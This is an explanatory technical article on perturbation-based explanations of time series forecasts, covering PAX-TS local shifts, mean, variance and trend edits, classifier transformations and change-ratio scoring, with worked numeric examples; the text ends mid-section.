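# Perturbation-based explanations of time series forecasts

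## What it means to perturb a forecaster's input

Time series forecasting is the prediction of a quantity's future values from its past ones, such as tomorrow's electricity load from the past week's. Classical statistical models do this with a few coefficients, which an analyst can read to see why a forecast came out high. Wang, Miliou and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting*, count ARIMA, a standard family of models built on weighted past values and past errors, as transparent for this reason. Deep neural networks can forecast better, but nobody can read their parameters in the same way. To explain a forecast by perturbation, the analyst changes some of the past values, runs the model again with the same parameters and looks at how far the forecast has moved.

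### The forecaster as a function

The *forecaster* f is the trained model that the analyst wants to explain. It takes an *input window* x, a table with d rows and b columns. Each row is a *channel* (a variable such as load or temperature), and each column is a past time step. The forecaster returns a forecast ŷ = f(x), a table with d rows and h columns, where the h future time steps make up the *horizon*. A *cell* is a single channel at a single time step of the input window. Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025) use these symbols in *PAX-TS*, a perturbation method designed for forecasts. Some forecasters predict only one channel, the target, and use the others as *covariates*, variables that help to predict it.

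A *perturbation* turns the input window x into a changed window x′, and the explanation is built from the difference f(x′) − f(x). One of the test cases in *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) is a weather record from Jena with 14 channels, where the forecaster takes 24 hours of data and predicts the next 24 hours of temperature. That makes 336 input cells and 24 outputs, so changing each cell once yields 8,064 differences for a single forecast.

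Most explanation methods were developed for classifiers, which return one label. A forecast is harder to explain, partly because it is many numbers in a fixed order. The past values that drive the next hour are often not the ones that drive the same hour tomorrow, as Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) note in *NVExplain*, so a single importance score per input hides differences the user may need to see. Users also ask about the shape of the curve. Kreuzer and colleagues list typical questions such as "Why is the forecast of productivity at 15:00 so low?" and how one could increase the forecast's trend. Part of a forecast also comes from no particular observation in the window. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, point to regular patterns, such as a daily rhythm, that the forecaster learns across the whole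 training set and combines with the recent values.

The other difficulty is that a forecast is a number, with no built-in contrast. A classifier has a decision boundary, so "why a cat?" already means "why a cat and not something else?". Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argue in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that the user has to supply the contrast for a number, for example by asking why an item is valued at 1,200 dollars and not at its usual 1,000. They illustrate this with an auction where the bids are 1,100 and 900 and the price is the higher bid. Relative to a price of zero, both bidders get roughly half the credit, but relative to a seller's base price of 1,000, only the higher bidder gets any. Someone who asks why tonight's load forecast is high also has to choose a reference, since the forecast may be high compared with last night and low compared with the same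 evening last week.

### A forecaster with two coefficients

The simplest useful case has one channel, two past steps and one future step:

next value = 0.6 × last value + 0.3 × the value before it

If the last value is 100 and the one before it is 90, the forecast is 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 90 = 87. Raising only the last value by 1 changes the forecast to 87.6, and raising only the earlier value by 1 changes it to 87.3. The increases, 0.6 and 0.3, are the model's coefficients, which the analyst has recovered without inspecting the model's internals.

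Perturbations are easy to interpret in this case. A shift of 10 moves the forecast ten times as far as a shift of 1, and a downward shift has the opposite effect of an equal upward shift. The effects of separate shifts add up, and a given shift has the same effect in every window. A longer horizon is slightly more complicated. To forecast two steps ahead, the formula is applied again with the first forecast as the new last value, which gives 0.66 × last value + 0.18 × the value before it. The last value now counts for slightly more than it did one step ahead, and the earlier value for much less. Neither coefficient appears in the original formula, but both could be found with two more perturbations.

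If the same forecaster's output is capped at 90, the forecaster is no longer linear. From the same window, raising the last value by 1 still adds 0.6 to the forecast, but raising it by 10 adds only 3, or 0.3 per unit, because the forecast reaches the cap. Lowering it by 10 still subtracts the full 6. If the window were 100 and then 110, the forecast would already be at the cap, and raising either value would have no effect. The effects of separate changes also no longer add up. Raising the last value by 5 adds 3 and raising the earlier one by 5 adds 1.5, but raising both by 5 adds 3, not 4.5.

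So this forecaster has no single coefficient for the last value. The measured effect depends on the size and direction of the change, the window it starts from, and whether neighbouring values change too. Economists face the same problem with impulse responses, which trace how a shock to one variable spreads through a system over the following periods. In the linear models they usually fit, the response is proportional to the shock and does not depend on the state of the economy when it hits, but *Identification of Impulse Response Functions for Nonlinear Dynamic Models* (2025) treats this as a very special case. In nonlinear models, the sign, size and timing of the shock may all matter, according to *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (2025). The same caution applies to perturbing a forecaster's input, although a perturbation only edits a window, while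 an impulse response follows a shock through a model of the whole system.

A perturbation-based explanation can depend on how much of the input is changed at once. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered parts of a photograph with grey squares and recorded how an image classifier's output changed. Only the larger squares produced a map centred on the photograph's main subject. Anyone perturbing a time series must similarly choose whether to change a single hour or a whole evening.

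### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An analyst who perturbs a window may want to know any of three things:

- *Sensitivity*: how far does the forecast move when an input changes slightly?
- *Dependence*: how much of the forecast rests on having that input at all?
- *Counterfactual*: which change to the window would produce a different forecast, one the user has specified?

The coefficients 0.6 and 0.3 measure how sensitive the forecast is to each input. To measure how much the forecast depends on an input, the analyst removes it. Most forecasters cannot handle a missing value, so the analyst must substitute a *replacement value*, and the result depends on which one is used. With zero as the replacement, the last value accounts for 60 of the 87 and the earlier one for 27. If the series averages 95 and the analyst uses that instead, the last value accounts for +3 and the earlier one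 for −1.5, because 90 is below average and lowers the forecast. In a linear model, as Letzgus and colleagues set out, an input's contribution is its coefficient times its difference from the reference point (here, the replacement value), whereas a sensitivity analysis uses only the coefficient and so gives every window the same explanation.

The two questions can lead to opposite rankings of the inputs. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. An extra dollar in the second would raise the prediction by 10 dollars, compared with 1.05 dollars for the first. But the first investment accounts for 105,000 dollars of the predicted capital and the second for only 10,000.

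An input's score can also have the opposite sign from the effect of raising that input. On a freezing day, temperature may get a large positive score in a load forecast because the cold has added demand compared with an average day, even though warmer weather would lower the load. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, for a broad class of scoring methods, a positive score does not in general mean that raising the input would raise the output. The class includes methods whose scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction. Such scores depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from the window being explained.

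For the counterfactual question, suppose the user wants a forecast of 90 instead of 87. Raising the last value by 5 would achieve this, as would raising the earlier one by 10, or raising the last by 4 and the earlier by 2. The third option is the smallest change by straight-line distance, but it changes two values instead of one, so "smallest" needs a definition. *ConTex* (Voets, Tercan and colleagues, 2026) adds the straight-line distance to the share of time steps altered, and searches for the window that minimises the sum while keeping the forecast inside chosen bounds. Its motivating case is a grid operator who wants to know how present demand would have to differ for a predicted peak not to appear. Sensitivities are a poor guide to such questions when the forecaster is nonlinear. With the ceiling at 90 in place, the last value still has a sensitivity of 0.6 at the original window, but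 no change will produce a forecast of 95.

Wang and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to pose the counterfactual problem for forecasts over a horizon. In their example, a forecaster takes 14 days of a product's sales as input and predicts the next 12. The user draws a rising band for those 12 days, and the algorithm alters the 14 past days until the forecast falls inside it. They call the result actionable and suggest that a marketing campaign could bring about the higher sales in the later days of the altered window. This seems too strong a claim, because those days have already passed. The altered window describes a past from which this forecaster would have produced the desired forecast. Using it as a plan for the next two weeks also assumes that the market responds as the forecaster does.

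### Explaining a model from outside

Perturbation methods are *post-hoc*, meaning they explain the outputs of a model that has already been trained. The alternative is to build the explanation into the forecaster. One version of the network N-BEATS, for example, produces a forecast as the sum of a trend and a seasonal part, which the user can inspect separately. Zheng and colleagues, who also build their explanation into the forecaster, object that a post-hoc explanation does not guarantee that the model computed the forecast that way. They also object that earlier interpretable designs were mostly tested for forecasting error and seldom for whether their visible parts explained the forecast faithfully. Explanations from both approaches therefore need to be tested.

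Most perturbation methods are also *model-agnostic*, meaning that they "treat the original model as a black box", as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) put it in *Why Should I Trust You?* The analyst only needs to be able to submit a window and receive a forecast; each such run is a *forward pass*. The main argument for this approach, given in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), is that the model can then be as flexible as the task requires. An analyst can also run the same tests on a neural network and a two-coefficient formula and compare the results. A method can be post-hoc without being model-agnostic. The search algorithm of Wang and colleagues works on a finished forecaster but follows its gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input, so it needs a differentiable model and access to its derivatives. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) observe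 in *Explaining by Removing* that gradients are themselves infinitesimally small perturbations.

Perturbation-based explanation is older than deep learning. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) traces it to work such as Leo Breiman's permutation importance of 2001, which shuffles one variable's values across a dataset and measures how much accuracy the model loses. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a grey patch over images to find where covering them most reduced a classifier's performance. Two years later Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which greys out random patches of an image, or deletes random words from a text, and fits a simple linear model to the responses. SHAP, introduced in 2017, scores inputs by their Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. Covert and colleagues later showed that 26 methods, including LIME,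 SHAP and permutation tests, work by simulating the removal of inputs. These methods were applied to time series later. In 2020 *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models*, by Schlegel, Keim and colleagues, was still planning a benchmark to test which techniques made for images and text would transfer. *TS-MULE* (2021) adapted LIME to forecasters by perturbing segments of the series, and TimeSHAP, from the same year, adapted SHAP to recurrent networks, though for classification. *TsSHAP* (2023), by Raykar, Jati and colleagues, still described the literature on explaining forecasts as relatively scarce. It computed SHAP values on a simpler model trained to imitate the forecaster. ShapTime scored segments of the input window by their effect on the forecast's mean, PAX-TS replaced removal with small, smoothed shifts, and in 2026 Zhao and colleagues scored every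 input cell separately for every future step.

All these methods can run the forecaster on a series that could never occur, such as an hourly electricity load that stays near 900 megawatts all evening except for a reading of exactly zero at 19:00. The forecaster's response to such a series may reveal little about the forecasts it makes in use.

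## How the input window is shifted, smoothed and rescaled

Kreuzer and colleagues designed PAX-TS to avoid implausible inputs, such as an hourly load that drops to exactly zero for one reading. The method raises or lowers one time step by a few per cent and moves the neighbouring steps part of the way with it, or it makes a small change to the mean, variance or trend of the whole window. It never deletes a reading. They smoothed the change across neighbouring steps because they expected this to give more plausible series than moving a single point would. Researchers who explain time series classifiers use different edits, which speed up, rescale, roughen or trim part of a series.

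### The local shift

A *local shift* raises or lowers the value at one time step, the centre, and moves its neighbours by smaller amounts. The analyst chooses the centre t and a scale α, which is 0.1 for a 10% rise and −0.1 for a 10% fall. Two weights then determine how far each of the other steps moves.

The *positional weight* depends on how far step i lies from the centre:

positional weight = exp(−s × ((i − t) / w)²) if i is within w steps of t, and 0 otherwise

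The width w is a whole number of time steps. A higher softness s makes the weight fall faster, despite the name. Kreuzer and colleagues set w = 2 and s = 1, which gives a weight of 1 at the centre, 0.78 one step away and 0.37 two steps away. Their windows had 20 time steps, so one local shift changes up to a quarter of the window.

The *amplitude weight* compares the neighbour's value with the centre's:

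amplitude weight = min(xᵢ, xₜ) / (max(xᵢ, xₜ) + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that guards against division by zero. If both values are positive, the weight lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the neighbour has nearly the same value as the centre, and close to 0 when one is many times the other. A sharp evening peak therefore pulls the quiet hours beside it up by less than it would pull up hours of similar load. The new value combines both weights with the scale:

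x′ᵢ = xᵢ + positional weight × amplitude weight × α × xᵢ

Suppose the window contains the values 100, 104, 150, 102 and 98, and the analyst raises the peak of 150 by 10%:

| Original value | Positional weight | Amplitude weight | Rise | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 102.5 |
| 104 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 5.6 | 109.6 |
| 150 | 1 | 1 | 15.0 | 165.0 |
| 102 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 5.4 | 107.4 |
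| 98 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 2.4 | 100.4 |

Without the amplitude weight, the 104 would have risen to 112.1.

Moving only the peak would give 100, 104, 165, 102 and 98. The climb into the peak, originally 46, would then be 61, compared with 55 under the local shift, so the local shift looks a little less like a faulty reading. But it is also a larger and less specific change. It adds 30.8 to the window in total, slightly more than half of it to the peak's neighbours.

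If the forecast then moves, it is impossible to tell from the test alone whether the peak or its neighbours moved it. Suppose the two-coefficient forecaster, which adds 0.6 × the last value to 0.3 × the value before it, has a window of 90 followed by 100. Raising only the last value by 10% adds 6 to the forecast, and raising only the earlier one by 10% adds 2.7. A local shift centred on the last value also raises the earlier one by 6.3, so the forecast rises by 7.9. A local shift centred on the earlier value also raises the last one by 7.0, so the forecast rises by 6.9, mostly because of the last value. The two steps now look about equally important, although one coefficient is twice the other. PAX-TS then divides each response by the size of the input change, but this does not separate the effects of the two values.

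The amplitude weight also acts differently around peaks and dips. If a neighbour is lower than the centre, its rise is proportional to the square of its value, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ and again by xᵢ / xₜ. If a neighbour is higher than the centre, xᵢ cancels out, so the rise doesn't depend on the neighbour's value. For example, raising a dip of 50 between neighbours of 100 and 200 by 10% lifts the dip by 5 and both neighbours by 3.9, although one neighbour is three times as far above the dip as the other. The higher neighbour moves less as a percentage of its own value, but around a dip the weight does little more than stop the neighbours from moving further than the centre.

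### Edges, zeros and negative values

The positional weight drops abruptly to zero. At w steps from the centre it equals exp(−s), or 0.37 with the published setting, and one step further out it is 0. If the five-value window had a sixth value of 98, that value would not change, but the 98 beside it would rise to 100.4. A larger w moves the drop further out without making it smaller, because the weight at the edge depends only on s.

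Raising both parameters together solves this. The shape of the curve depends only on s / w², so w = 4 and s = 4 give the same weights as before at one and two steps away. The weights at three and four steps are 0.11 and 0.02, and the remaining drop is negligible. However, the shift now changes nine time steps instead of five, which is nearly half of a 20-step window.

A local shift causes a different problem at the end of the input window. In the middle of a flat series at 100, a 10% local shift makes a bump that rises and falls again. At the last time step, only the rising half of the bump fits in the window, so the series ends at 103.7, 107.8 and 110. A forecaster that extrapolates recent growth will respond to this ramp as well as to the higher final value. The total change is also smaller, 21 instead of 33. Many forecasters rely heavily on the last step, so an analyst should be careful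 about comparing its score with those of earlier steps.

Kreuzer and colleagues define the local shift for positive series, and the formula depends on that condition. A value of zero cannot move, because 10% of zero is zero. The amplitude weight between a zero and any positive neighbour is also zero, so the neighbours don't move either. One of their ten datasets is monthly rainfall in Mumbai. In original units, a local shift centred on a month without rain leaves the window unchanged, so the *change ratio*, which divides the forecast's response by the size of the input change, would require dividing by zero.

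The amplitude weight and the size of a percentage change also depend on the unit of measurement. A temperature of 5 °C next to a centre of 20 °C has an amplitude weight of 0.25. In kelvin, the same temperatures are 278 and 293, and the weight is 0.95. A 10% rise at the centre is 2 degrees when measured in Celsius and 29 degrees when measured in kelvin.

Negative values can push the amplitude weight outside its intended range. For example, a centre of 2 and a neighbour of −1 give a weight of −0.5, while a centre of −1 and a neighbour of −2 give a weight of 2. Raw loads or sales may never be negative, but Kreuzer and colleagues scaled all their inputs to zero mean and unit variance. This *standardisation* makes every below-average value negative.

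The five-value window shows how much this could matter. Its mean is 110.8 and its standard deviation is 19.7, so standardising it by its own statistics gives −0.55, −0.35, 1.99, −0.45 and −0.65. Applying the same 10% local shift to these numbers and converting back gives 100.1, 104.1, 153.9, 102.2 and 98.2. The peak rises by 3.9 instead of 15, because the formula now takes 10% of its distance from the mean rather than 10% of its value. The neighbours hardly change, so the result is close to shifting the peak alone, which the smoothing was meant to improve on.

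Below-average centres are worse because a percentage increase makes their negative normalised values more negative. A 10% rise centred on the first value turns −0.55 into −0.60, which lowers the original reading from 100 to 98.9. PAX-TS uses the sign of α to decide which way the input moved, so a forecast that rises and falls with this input would appear to do the opposite. The amplitude weight can also become very large. With a centre of −0.1 and a neighbour of −2 one step away, the weight is 20, so the centre moves by 0.01 standard deviations and the neighbour by 3.1.

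All this depends on whether the shift comes before or after the scaling, and Kreuzer and colleagues do not say which. One of their figures plots the original and perturbed windows between about 1,200 and 1,550, apparently in the series' own units. This suggests they shifted the series first, but they could also have converted the values back for the plot. The same uncertainty affects comparisons with other methods. Zhao and colleagues rank input cells by PAX-TS sensitivity as an alternative to their own scores, and they use standardised inputs with a training mean of about zero.

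An analyst can avoid the problem by perturbing the original values and then scaling them with the mean and standard deviation saved from training. Some software already works in this order. Nixtla's *time series scaling*, a guide to a forecasting library, describes how the library can scale each series internally and convert the forecasts back, so the user only handles values in original units. Working in original units avoids the negative numbers that standardisation creates, but not those already in the data, such as winter temperatures in Celsius.

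### Changing the mean, variance and trend

An analyst may also want to know what the forecast would be if demand had been higher all week, or more variable. PAX-TS can change the mean μ of the window by adding the same amount to every value:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + αμ

With α = 0.1, the five-value window becomes 111.1, 115.1, 161.1, 113.1 and 109.1. To change the variance, PAX-TS stretches the values away from their mean:

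x′ᵢ = μ + (xᵢ − μ) × √(1 + α)

Variance is based on squared distances from the mean, so multiplying every distance by √1.1, or about 1.049, raises the variance by 10%. The window becomes 99.5, 103.7, 151.9, 101.6 and 97.4, with the same mean. Kreuzer and colleagues note that the analyst could change higher moments, such as skew, in the same way with different equations.

Scaling affects these changes too. If the analyst standardises each window by its own mean before perturbing it, μ is zero and the mean change does nothing. Some forecasters also normalise internally, subtracting each window's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then reversing both steps on the output. Adding 11 to every input of such a model raises every forecast value by 11, whatever the network has learned. Stretching the window around its mean also stretches the forecast around that mean. These effects come from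 the normalisation step, so the analyst can predict them without running the model.

Changing the trend takes more work, because a window can slope upwards for reasons that have nothing to do with a trend. A load series that starts at midnight and ends at noon rises simply because people wake up. PAX-TS therefore estimates the slope from a smoothed copy of the series:

1. Average the window over a moving stretch of k time steps, where k is the length of one season, such as 12 for monthly data with a yearly cycle.
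2. Fit a straight line to the averages by least squares. This gives an intercept a and a slope m per time step.
3. Change the slope to m′ = m + z, where z = αm for a rising or flat line and −αm for a falling one. A positive α therefore makes a rising trend steeper and a falling trend flatter.
4. Choose a new intercept a′, and add the difference between the new line and the old one to the original series: x′ᵢ = xᵢ + (a′ − a) + z × (i − 1).

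The seasonal pattern survives because the smoothed copy is used only to find the slope. But the method needs a window long enough for the averaging. With the 20-step windows of the PAX-TS experiments and a season of 12 months, only nine complete averages fit. Hourly data with a daily cycle would need k = 24, which is longer than the window. Kreuzer and colleagues say they chose k for each dataset but not how they handled this case. The method also cannot add a trend to a window that has none, since 10% of a zero slope is zero.

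The new intercept determines where the old and new lines cross. The *left-fixed* variant keeps the first value in place, the *right-fixed* variant keeps the last, and the *symmetric* variant turns the line around its midpoint. Take a 20-step window that rises by 2 per step from 100 to 138, and make the trend 10% steeper, so that z = 0.2. The last column below gives the response of the two-coefficient forecaster:

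| Variant | New intercept a′ | First value | Last value | Change in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-fixed | a | 100 | 141.8 | +3.36 |
| Symmetric | a − ½(b − 1)z | 98.1 | 139.9 | +1.65 |
| Right-fixed | a − (b − 1)z | 96.2 | 138 | −0.06 |

All three windows have the same slope, but the forecasts differ because this forecaster responds mainly to the level of the last two values, which the left-fixed variant raises by nearly 4. Kreuzer and colleagues used the left-fixed variant because it gave the best results in early experiments, though they do not define "best". An analyst who reports that a steeper trend raises the forecast should check that this still holds when the last value stays fixed. If it does not, the finding may only be that higher recent values raise the forecast.

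The properties also overlap when PAX-TS perturbs the window's maximum or minimum, which it does by centring a local shift on that value. In the five-value example, raising the maximum by 10% also raises the mean by 5.6% and the variance by 51%. A forecaster that responds only to the mean would therefore seem to respond to the maximum as well.

The same α also produces changes of different sizes across perturbations. On the five values, a 10% setting moves the window by a straight-line distance of 24.8 for the mean, 17.2 for the local shift, 2.2 for the variance and only 0.3 for the left-fixed trend (with no seasonal averaging). Comparing the raw responses would therefore be misleading. Kreuzer and colleagues use scales of 1%, 5% and 10% in both directions for every perturbation, and rely on the change ratio to make the responses comparable.

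### Transformations made for classifiers

The PAX-TS changes leave every event at its original time. In many recordings, though, the timing is what varies. Abanda, Mori and Lozano (2022), in *Ad-hoc explanation for time series classification*, built an explanation method around this kind of variation, with four transformations that each have an everyday interpretation. The details appear in Abanda (2021), in *Contributions to Time Series Classification*, the doctoral thesis that contains the same work:

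- *Warp* speeds up or slows down a chosen interval. A level of 0.7 squeezes ten time steps into seven, with each new value a weighted average of its two nearest old ones.
- *Scale* multiplies every value in the interval by a constant, between 0.7 and 1.3 in the experiments.
- *Noise* adds random Gaussian values to the interval. Their standard deviation is between 1% and 9% of the series' range, so a 5% level on the five-value window would mean a standard deviation of 2.6.
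- *Slice* keeps the interval, discards everything before and after it, and moves what is left to the start of the series.

To explain one classification, Abanda made 500 copies of the series and applied the transformation to a random interval of each. (A slice keeps only that interval.) The *robustness* of the classification is the share of copies that keep the original class. In one dataset, a sensor tracks a hand that either raises a gun or mimes it with a pointed finger. With a warp of 0.7, a nearest-neighbour classifier assigned only 45% of the copies of one gun recording to the gun class. The most important interval was the raising of the gun, so Abanda could report that a faster movement would probably have changed the classification, which a local shift could not have shown.

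Unlike the local shift, the scale transformation multiplies every value in the chosen section by the same level, so the change starts and stops abruptly at the section's edges. Applied at a level of 1.1 to the middle three of the five values, it gives 100, 114.4, 165, 112.2 and 98. It has the same problem with negative numbers, because a level above 1 lowers them. In a recording of the pointing gesture, Abanda interprets a scale level of 1.2 at the hip as a *lower* hand, which makes sense if the recorded values there are below zero.

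Abanda took warp and slice partly from *data augmentation*, which means training a model on altered copies of its data. *Data Augmentation techniques in time series domain* (2022) describes a version of warping called window warping, which speeds up or slows down one section of a series by a factor of two. *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Time Series Classification* (2020) found that slicing and window warping worked well for most datasets and models. Cutting a series into pieces and shuffling them severely reduced accuracy. Warping the entire time axis also did poorly, probably because it distorted the series too much. These results only indirectly support using the same edits in explanations. Augmentation works when the altered series still belongs to its class, whereas these explanations require alterations that change the predicted class. An altered series can also help train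 a classifier even if a forecaster would never receive one like it.

*Local Explanation Methods for Time Series Classification Models*, a later paper by other researchers, combines perturbations of speed and scale with the standard scoring methods LIME and SHAP, again for classifiers.

The four transformations are harder to use on a forecaster than on a classifier. Scale and noise can be applied unchanged, although noise is random, so the analyst has to average over several draws. Warp and slice change the length of the series. Abanda chose not to pad or trim the results, and so could only test classifiers that accept series of different lengths. Many forecasters require a fixed number of time steps, so the analyst has to restore the original length, for example by adding older history at the start of a window that a warp has shortened.

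Where the gap falls also matters more for a forecast than for a class label, because the last input step comes immediately before the first forecast step. Cutting off the oldest part of the window shows how much history the forecaster needs, but cutting off the newest part makes the forecast start earlier, so the analyst compares forecasts for different hours. Abanda's slice moves the remaining piece to the start of the window, which would make sense for a forecaster only if the window then ended where the piece did.

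Warping also assumes that the process can run at different speeds. An arm movement or a heartbeat can speed up, but the daily cycle of electricity demand follows the clock. If the analyst compresses ten hours of load into seven and keeps the start of the window fixed, everything afterwards moves three hours earlier, so the evening peak appears at 16:00 instead of 19:00. A forecaster that also uses the hour of the day as a covariate would then receive evening load labelled as afternoon. For a series tied to the calendar, the small local shift is probably more realistic, although keeping the changes small does not guarantee a series that could occur.

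## How changes in the forecast become an explanation

Each perturbed window gives a new forecast, which may differ from the original at every step of the horizon. PAX-TS reduces this difference to one number by dividing the change in a single property of the forecast, such as its maximum, by the size of the input change. Repeating this for every input step and every forecast step shows which past values affect which predicted values.

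### The change ratio

Kreuzer and colleagues set out the procedure as their Algorithm 1, which takes one window, one type of perturbation and a set of scales:

1. Choose a *property of interest* π, a function that turns a forecast into one number. It could be the forecast's maximum, its trend or its value at 15:00.
2. Run the forecaster on the original window to get ŷ.
3. For each scale α, perturb the window, measure the distance Δ between the original and perturbed windows, and run the forecaster again to get ŷ′.
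4. Compute the change ratio, (π(ŷ′) − π(ŷ)) / Δ.
5. Reverse the sign of the ratio if α is negative, then average over all the scales.

The sign needs correcting because a distance is never negative. If raising an input raises the forecast and lowering it lowers the forecast, the two ratios have opposite signs and would cancel out in the average.

As an example, take the two-coefficient forecaster with its output capped at 90, and a window of 90 followed by 100, which gives a forecast of 87. The table applies a local shift centred on the last value, at the six scales used for PAX-TS:

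| Scale | Change in forecast | Distance Δ | Change ratio | Sign corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | −7.89 | 11.82 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| −5% | −3.95 | 5.91 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| −1% | −0.79 | 1.18 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| +1% | +0.79 | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| +5% | +3.00 | 5.91 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| +10% | +3.00 | 11.82 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average is 0.57, which doesn't match the forecaster's response at any of the six scales. The separate ratios are more informative because they show that something stops the forecast from rising. Averaging can also hide a response completely. If the forecast rises by the same amount whether an input goes up or down, the corrected ratios cancel and the score is zero, as it would be for an input that has no effect on the forecast.

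Averaging helps when the response is slightly curved. The ratios from upward and downward shifts then have small errors in opposite directions, so pairing each scale with its opposite removes most of the error. The result is close to the slope of the response at the original window, so the score measures sensitivity rather than dependence.

Kreuzer and colleagues do not define the distance Δ. The examples here use Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, but a different measure can change whether one perturbation appears to affect the forecast more than another. Suppose a forecaster returns the mean of its window, and the window is 100, 104, 150, 102 and 98. With Euclidean distance, raising the whole window scores 0.45 and a local shift centred on the peak scores 0.36. If Δ is instead the sum of the absolute changes, both score 0.20. If it is the largest single change,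 they score 1.00 and 0.41.

The choice of forecast property also affects the score. Converting a load series from megawatts to kilowatts leaves the score for the forecast's mean unchanged but multiplies the score for its variance by 1,000, so the two scores should not share a colour scale.

### From scores to a map

To build a map, the analyst centres a local shift on each input step in turn and treats the value at each forecast step as a separate property. With 20 input steps and 20 forecast steps, this gives 400 scores. With six scales, computing them takes only 121 forward passes, because each pass returns all 20 forecast values.

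Here is the map for the two-coefficient forecaster without its cap, for the same window of 90 and 100. The coefficients are in brackets:

| Forecast step | Shift centred on the earlier value | Shift centred on the last value |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | 0.61 (0.30) | 0.67 (0.60) |
| Two steps ahead | 0.55 (0.18) | 0.65 (0.66) |

The map correctly ranks the last value first in both rows, but the margin is small even two steps ahead, where the last value's coefficient is nearly four times the other value's.

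Kreuzer and colleagues call these scores correlations, which is misleading because a correlation describes how two quantities vary together in data and always lies between −1 and 1. These scores are change ratios, which come from editing the input and are not limited to that range.

An analyst can use the same scores to answer a narrower question by choosing a different property of the forecast. Kreuzer and colleagues used MultiPatchFormer, a transformer network, to forecast from one window of CIF, a set of monthly financial series. They scored every input step by its effect on the forecast's maximum. The first 19 steps had positive scores and the last had a negative one, so raising the most recent value would have lowered that maximum.

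Algorithm 1 can also average over a whole dataset to give a general picture of the forecaster. An input that raises the forecast in half the windows and lowers it in the other half would score near zero. One remedy is to average the sizes of the effects and ignore their signs. Prior Labs' *time series interpretability*, a software guide, does this with SHAP values to find which groups of inputs had the largest influence across many windows. Kreuzer and colleagues also use absolute values to summarise how channels affect one another, but their maps of time steps keep the signs.

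### What the score means for a linear forecaster

For a linear forecaster, it is possible to work out exactly what the score measures. Let one forecast value be w₁x₁ + … + w_b x_b plus a constant. A local shift changes each input xᵢ by α × vᵢ, where vᵢ is the positional weight times the amplitude weight times xᵢ. The weights depend on the original window and not on α. The forecast therefore changes by α × (w₁v₁ + … + w_b v_b), and the distance Δ is |α| times the length of v. After the sign correction, α cancels out:

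score = w₁u₁ + … + w_b u_b, where uᵢ = vᵢ / √(v₁² + … + v_b²)

The score is a weighted mix of the coefficients around the centre. For a shift centred on the peak of the five-value window, the weights u are 0.14, 0.33, 0.87, 0.31 and 0.14. The next table gives the scores of four simple forecasters, and compares them with the effect of raising the peak alone by 1:

| Forecast | Score at the peak | Effect of raising the peak alone |
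|---|---|---|
| The peak value | 0.87 | 1 |
| The value after the peak | 0.31 | 0 |
| The peak minus the value before it | 0.54 | 1 |
| The mean of all five values | 0.36 | 0.2 |

A forecaster that ignores the peak and copies the next value still gets a score of 0.31 at the peak. One that uses the peak's height above the previous value gets only 0.54, because the shift raises both values and so part of the effect cancels. The forecaster that averages all five values gets a score above its coefficient of 0.2, because the shift moves all five in the same direction.

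The smoothing shrinks scores most for forecasters that respond to differences between neighbouring steps. Suppose the window is flat, and consider a step far from either edge. The score is 2.09 for a forecaster whose coefficients are all 1, but its magnitude is only 0.11 for one whose coefficients alternate between 1 and −1, although each input matters just as much. An analyst reading the map would conclude that the second forecaster barely uses its inputs.

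Smoothing also blurs a seasonal pattern. In a flat window, if a forecaster uses a single input step, the scores are 0.63 at that step, 0.49 one step away and 0.23 two steps away. With daily data, a forecaster that relies only on the same day last week would appear to use five of the seven days. In an uneven window, the blur is narrower because the amplitude weight reduces how much the neighbouring steps move.

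To avoid the blur, the analyst can raise the softness s until only the centre moves, but this makes the window more jagged. For a linear forecaster, the analyst can often recover the coefficients afterwards, because the weights u are known and the scores form a set of simultaneous equations. In the two-value example, solving these equations returns 0.6 and 0.3 exactly. This method is less reliable for long windows, where different sets of coefficients can produce nearly the same scores.

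The derivation also accounts for a result from Kreuzer and colleagues' early experiments, in which change ratios tended to be nearly constant across scales of the same sign and opposite scales gave nearly opposite ratios. They take this as a reason to use few scales, at most four in practice. For a linear forecaster, these patterns are exact when the property is the forecast's mean, its trend or its value at one step. A smooth nonlinear forecaster behaves almost linearly over a small enough range, so one would expect near-constant ratios from changes of 1% to 10%. Such ratios do not show that the forecaster would respond in the same way to a change of 50%, or that the perturbed windows were plausible.

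### When the model standardises each window

Some scores reveal nothing about what the forecaster has learned. A forecaster that standardises each window internally computes the following, where μ and σ are the window's mean and standard deviation and g is the network:

f(x) = σ × g((x − μ) / σ) + μ

Suppose the analyst multiplies every value in the window by a positive number a and adds c. The mean becomes aμ + c and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so the standardised window is the same as before. The network returns the same output, and reversing the steps gives:

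f(ax + c) = a f(x) + c, for any positive a

This holds whatever g has learned, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that software often adds to σ to avoid dividing by zero. Two of the PAX-TS perturbations are changes of this kind.

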